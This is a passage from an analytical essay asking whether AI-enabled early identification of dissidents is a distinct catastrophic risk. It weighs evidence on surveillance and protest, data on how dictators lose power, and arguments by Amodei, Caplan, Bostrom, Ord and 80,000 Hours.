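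| Saudi Arabia | Jailed well-known critics | The prisoners dissented less and their followers more | Yes, on Twitter |
| Chinese prefectures | Bought face recognition | Weather that favours unrest produced less of it | Unknown |
| Chinese streets | Installed cameras | Fewer protests nearby, but no reliable change across the city | Unknown |
| English Wikipedia | Monitored internet communications, which a leak revealed | Less reading about sensitive subjects | Mostly no |

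People could see the surveillance or punishment in several of these cases, so visibility alone cannot explain why some of them protested more. The last column may offer a better explanation. In Poland and Saudi Arabia, people angry about repression could turn to others who felt the same way, while a person who read about PRISM and decided not to open an article on dirty bombs was usually alone. If this explanation is right, a government that acts before people organise would make a backlash less likely. But two cases are weak evidence for this, especially as the Polish effect on protest became uncertain after the correction.

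Hager and Krakowski speculate about other reasons why digital surveillance might provoke less protest than the Polish secret police did. It is harder to see, people can avoid some of it by staying offline, and it does not need informers, so people have no reason to prove to their friends that they are loyal. The first two reasons would apply less to a state that confronted people with their private messages or tracked their phones.

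The Chinese results also suggest that the effect of surveillance depends on whether the police can act on what they see. Cameras had little citywide effect unless software could match faces to names, and protests fell in cities that checked whether grid workers were patrolling and reporting properly. Similarly, a language model's list of suspects might make little difference in a town where nobody followed it up.

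None of these designs isolates the effect of early identification by language models. To do that, researchers would need to compare cities that started at different times to use such models to rank people's posts, and whose cameras, police numbers and supervision of grid workers stayed the same. They would also need records of whom the police visited or detained as a result, and a protest count from a source the police could not influence. The governments most likely to hold such records have little reason to release them.

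## Is this a distinct catastrophic risk?

Without such records, nobody can show from past cases that early identification leads to catastrophe. People who worry that it could have to argue the point step by step, roughly like this:

1. AI makes it cheap for a state to read and judge what almost everybody writes and says.
2. A state that does this can identify likely opponents early and stop them from organising.
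3. Machines take over so much of the work of repression that the ruler needs few human helpers.
4. No outside force, such as a foreign army or the example of freer countries, brings the regime down or makes it change.
5. Repression could therefore last for generations and cover an enormous number of people.

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* comes closest to making the whole argument. He thinks powerful AI may make it possible to "generate a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government", including people who have never said so, and to find disloyal groups as they form and suppress them. He defines powerful AI as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He says he does not mean to communicate certainty "or even likelihood".

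Amodei has commercial and political interests in this subject. Anthropic has supplied AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and he recommends arming democracies with AI and refusing to sell advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A warning that AI could become this powerful is also good advertising for a company that makes it. These interests do not make his argument wrong, and he lists AI companies among the possible abusers, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job.

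Other writers have developed parts of the argument in more detail. "The Totalitarian Threat", economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explains why the outside world matters so much. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses how AI reduces the need for human helpers.

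### Reading everyone

The claim that AI makes reading people's messages cheap has the best evidence, including the prices Ibrahim and Zaki measured. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, whom Kling quotes in *1984 finally has arrived*, point out that a program that reads messages doesn't have to be paid. Computing costs money, but far less than wages.

Watching what people do and say in person would cost more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that continuous video and audio monitoring of everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global economic output if it cost about $140 a year per person. At that price, monitoring 10 million people would cost $1.4 billion a year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, but cameras, storage and AI analysis were all getting cheaper when he wrote.

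A state can still read only what it can collect, and people can meet in a kitchen or use an encrypted app. Amodei replies that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, and that states could build recording devices or take over existing ones. This assumes much more than that AI can read messages cheaply. Many governments would not need these abilities, though, because they already control the phone network and require people to register accounts under their real names.

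### Stopping people from organising

A complete list of people who disagree with the government would be too long to be much use. If 40% of 10 million adults opposed the government and 1,000 of them would organise a protest, the list would have 4 million names, or 4,000 for each organiser. No published test shows that anyone can pick out those 1,000. A government that acts harshly on poor predictions faces the calibration dilemma.

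A state that read private messages continuously might not have to predict anything. It could wait until Tomas asked three colleagues to meet on Thursday, and send an officer on Wednesday. Recognising an invitation is far easier than forecasting one, as the EMBERS warnings in Brazil showed. The government would get much the same result as it would from early identification, even though Tomas would already have begun to organise.

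Neither method would work well against a crowd that gathers without organisers, as in Leipzig in 1989. Still, some evidence suggests that digital methods reduce protest overall. According to Democracy Digest, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright found that autocracies that use digital repression face a lower risk of protests than those that don't. But digital repression is a broad category, and governments that can afford it may also have better police.

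Caplan accepts that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent, but thinks it is unlikely to make totalitarian rule last longer, because such regimes were already extremely stable while their leaders remained committed. After Stalin's death, he writes, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid.

This argument is persuasive for the Soviet Union under Stalin or Brezhnev, but most autocracies have never had that much control. Cheap surveillance would probably make more difference to the weaker rulers in Slantchev and Matush's model than to a state that already has an informer in every workplace.

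### Crowds and insiders

Preventing protest protects a ruler from the public, but many rulers lose power to their own colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by unconstitutional means, which excludes elections, natural deaths and hereditary successions. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, he gives the causes for the 303 leaders whose fall he could classify:

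| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Even if early identification had prevented every uprising and all the public pressure, it would have directly saved only 62 of these leaders, or about 20%.

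Lock-in depends more on how long a regime survives than on how long any one leader does. One general can replace another without changing anything for the public. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown*, calculate that treating a change of leader as a change of regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50%.

Revolts are also much more likely than coups to lead to democracy. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that between 1950 and 2012, democracy followed 45% of revolts that toppled an autocrat but only 10% of successful coups. At those rates, Svolik's 32 uprisings would have produced about 14 democracies and his 205 removals by insiders about 20. Coups have also become rarer. Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but coups accounted for fewer than 10% in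 the decade to 2012. The share who fell amid revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War.

Protest also affects what insiders do. Dahl and Gleditsch find that coups are likely to spur democratic change when they happen during popular mobilisation. In Romania in 1989, the army refused to keep using force after protests spread across the country. If nobody had dared to protest, the generals would have had less reason to abandon Ceaușescu.

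A ruler could also use the software to watch his colleagues, and prediction is much easier in a small group with a high base rate. Suppose that 10 of 200 senior officials would join a plot, and that a test flags 90% of plotters and 1% of everyone else. It would flag nine plotters and about two loyal officials, so its precision would be about 82%, compared with 0.9% when a government uses the same test to find protest organisers in the whole population. Senior officials are practised at hiding their opinions, so the real error rates would be higher. But even if the test wrongly flagged 20% of the loyal officials, the ruler could dismiss all 47 flagged officials and keep more than three-quarters of the 200.

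Caplan doubts that surveillance would find the most dangerous insiders, whom he calls "closet sceptics within the party", and thinks that identifying them might take something like a brain scan. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms led to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Caplan notes that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear. A model analysing Gorbachev's letters in 1985 might well have classified him as a loyal communist who wanted the system to work better.

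Watching insiders would be risky for the ruler too. Svolik argues that the only effective check on a dictator is his allies' threat to replace him, and that a few rulers, such as Stalin, gain enough power to escape it. Surveillance could help a ruler gain that much power, but allies who expected this might replace him first. The official in charge of the system would also know everyone's secrets, possibly including the ruler's.

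### Doing without helpers

Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out orders, and people are often unwilling to be inhumane beyond a certain point. AI systems might have no such limit. Forethought similarly warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same work, observes that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power.

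Human reluctance has been an unreliable protection. It helped in Romania, but during the Great Terror the NKVD found enough officers to shoot hundreds of thousands of people. Staff shortages have limited repression more consistently, and even in China, visiting and harassing people takes a lot of labour. If enforcement is the main limit, a better list of suspects may not lead to many more arrests.

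Governments can partly avoid this limit with measures that need no officer, such as using a computer to refuse a passport, block a train ticket or turn a health code red. But such mild measures may not stop anyone from organising, and a government still needs police, or machines that can do their job, to detain someone.

Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could follow every citizen. A ruler with such a force would hardly need to identify dissidents early, because the drones could disperse any crowd as soon as it formed. Automated enforcement therefore makes lasting repression more plausible while reducing its reliance on early identification.

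Replacing people with AI could also make the ruler easier to overthrow. Forethought, which is mainly concerned with coups, warns that the leaders of AI projects could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. A dictator whose soldiers are machines has to trust the people who built and maintain them, and a few of those engineers might be able to carry out a coup that once required a group of generals.

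### Citizens with AI

Opponents of a government can also use AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about technology in general. He says that the internet and encrypted messages have given rebels new tools, and that governments and rebels may stay in balance or the advantage may shift towards freedom. But he sees a credible chance that it will shift towards control. An older version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes Ord's discussion at length.

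Amodei replies that only comparably powerful AI could defend people against an AI-enabled autocracy, and that the population would not have access to it. This is too simple, because people can already download capable models. Tomas could use one to disguise his writing style in posts, translate a leaflet or learn how to use a safer messaging app.

However, Tomas could not get the police's phone records, identity database or power to arrest. The police can compare everyone's messages to see who is angry about the same school, while he sees only what others choose to show him. A better model would not give him the police's data or powers, so AI probably helps the government more than its opponents.

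### Help from outside

Foreign countries have ended some of the worst regimes by force, including Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks they also ended others by example. Senior communists travelled abroad, saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow new ideas and falls further behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

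Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule would be much more stable under a single world government, or if a few totalitarian states divided the world between them. Amodei similarly worries about rival autocracies, each with powerful AI, that cannot conquer one another but can repress their own people.

AI could weaken the outside check even without either of these outcomes. If AI systems could do most of a country's scientific research, its rulers could shut out foreign influence without falling so far behind. Amodei also fears that a country with a lead in AI could use its systems to build better ones and become impossible to catch.

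For now, many countries are still democracies. The current version of 80,000 Hours' article cites V-Dem, a research institute that counts 91, more than half of the countries in its data. But democracies cannot easily force a large state with nuclear weapons to change, and such a state could repress hundreds of millions of people without dominating any other country. Caplan himself notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been more durable than totalitarian ones. Many of them make people prosperous enough that news from abroad does little to threaten their rule.

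### How long, and how large?

Even if a regime read everything, prevented every protest, needed few helpers and had nothing to fear from abroad, its ruler would eventually die. The argument therefore also depends on each new ruler wanting to continue the repression. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of its slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan thinks communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. In his view, it moderated because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, although the systems could have been sustained.

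Better surveillance of the public would not have changed Khrushchev's mind. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead give an AI system control of the army and police and tell it to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death, with error-correcting software to stop those goals from drifting. Such a system would be very different from a program that reads people's posts.

Ord counts an oppressive regime as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, though it does not have to last for millions of years. If the regime eventually ends and leaves humanity's chances intact, he calls it a dark age. By that standard, 80 years of AI-assisted dictatorship in one large country would probably not be an existential catastrophe, though it could still do catastrophic harm.

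The harm might also differ from that of earlier dictatorships. Caplan says the most brutal twentieth-century governments killed more than 100 million civilians, but thinks they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep power. Those governments killed mainly to remake human nature. A ruler who only wanted to stay in office, and could find the few people who threatened him, might kill far fewer people than Stalin while preventing just as many from choosing how to live.

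### Published estimates

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He called this a guess, made mainly to clarify the debate. In a post on Econlib (2008), he wrote that such an outcome was "probably more likely than most people think". His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one is left. He also adjusted it for cheap genetic screening but not for better surveillance, which fits his view that surveillance matters little.

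80,000 Hours estimated the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three numbers:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Technology, particularly AI, makes permanent rule possible | 25% |
| Somebody tries to use it for that purpose | 25% |
| The attempt succeeds | 5% |
| All three | about 0.3% |

These are also judgements, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about all of them. If the chance of success were 20% instead of 5%, the total would be 1.25%.

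The two estimates are closer than they look, because a 5% risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% a century. They cover different outcomes, though, since Caplan's requires a world government. Neither estimate uses data on how often surveillance has prolonged a dictatorship, and neither shows how much of the risk comes from identifying dissidents early. Amodei gives no probability for his surveillance scenario.

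### Surveillance as protection

Bostrom argues that preventive surveillance might one day save civilisation. He compares inventing things to pulling balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a single black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would fail, because a few people would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. If one person in a million would do so, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

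Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. The changes include much stronger global governance, and policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts to prepare an attack.

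Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing could involve. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what each person is doing and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He also thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The hypothetical test for protest organisers had about the same ratio, with 111 harmless people flagged for each organiser. Many people might accept that ratio to save a city, but accepting it to stop a demonstration would be indefensible.

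Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and says it gives one reason for more surveillance, which other considerations may outweigh. He does not conclude that states should build the system. He warns that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that building such a system in advance would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". The hypothesis supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and complaining about a school's heating is not such an act. But a device that could pick up someone planning an attack could also pick up Tomas making that complaint.

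Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* overstates Bostrom's position by saying he presents universal surveillance as the only defence against a global catastrophe. Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The mistake is understandable, because his summary for policymakers says civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general defence against technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction. But he also describes partial defences, such as background checks in biology laboratories and closer control of companies that make DNA.

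Two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum dispute Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first point is weak if 8,000 people would be enough to cause one. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that states may misuse surveillance and that vaccines or protective equipment could reduce the danger instead. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The simplest version of this comparison treats the draws as independent, so it leaves out the way a later invention, such as a vaccine, can make an earlier one safer.

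Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of catastrophe will lead countries to unite under a world government, which could itself cause a catastrophe by becoming totalitarian with no free country left outside it. Bostrom answers part of this concern by suggesting that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the system. Such safeguards might work in a country with strong courts, but a dictator would have no reason to include them.

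### A pathway or an amplifier?

Identifying dissidents before they organise could itself be a pathway to catastrophe, or it could mainly make other dangers worse. One way to tell is to imagine removing this ability and nothing else. The state would still have its censors, cameras, informers, soldiers and propaganda, and could still punish people once they had organised. If the expected harm still fell sharply, early identification should count as a separate risk.

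| Route to catastrophe | What does most of the harm | Likely effect of removing early identification |
|---|---|---|
| Mass detention of a minority, as in Xinjiang | A decision to detain people, with camps and officers to do it | Small, because officials could choose people by religion, relatives or quota |
| A coup by a few people with AI-controlled forces | Control of weapons and computer systems | Very small |
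| Conquest by a state with much better AI | Military superiority | Very small |
| Indoctrination by personalised AI propaganda | Changes in what people believe | Small, because there would be fewer opponents to find |
| An autocracy whose soldiers might not fire on a crowd | The absence of any organised opposition | Possibly large |

The last case is the best candidate for a separate pathway. A government that cannot rely on its army has to stop large protests from starting. If it is also too poor to hire an informer for every workplace, software might be the only way to find the people who would start a protest. Dozens of governments could buy the same system, and together they might prevent reform for hundreds of millions of people. But a weak government may also lack good records and police who will act on a list of names, and an unplanned protest could still bring it down.

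Specialists mostly describe surveillance as one part of a larger danger. 80,000 Hours quotes the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, who counts "robust totalitarianism" among four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. Dafoe thinks lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and digital records of people's lives could all contribute to it. Klein's view that AI has not fundamentally changed whom governments target also suggests that AI amplifies an existing danger. Amodei comes closer to treating surveillance as a separate pathway when he says that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without weapons. Even then, surveillance would be combined with propaganda, and much of it could involve reading messages after people had started to organise.

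The test also applies to 80,000 Hours' calculation. If a would-be permanent ruler's chance of success fell from 5% to 4% without early identification, the overall risk would fall only from about 0.31% to 0.25%. If the chance fell to 1%, the overall risk would be about 0.06%, and early identification would account for most of the risk. The smaller change seems more likely, because a ruler who could defeat foreign rivals and solve succession would presumably have other ways to deal with protesters.

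This could change if prediction improved much faster than automated enforcement. For some years, a government might then have software that could reliably identify future organisers, but still depend on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Early identification would matter most in that period because it could prevent the protests that would test the soldiers' loyalty.
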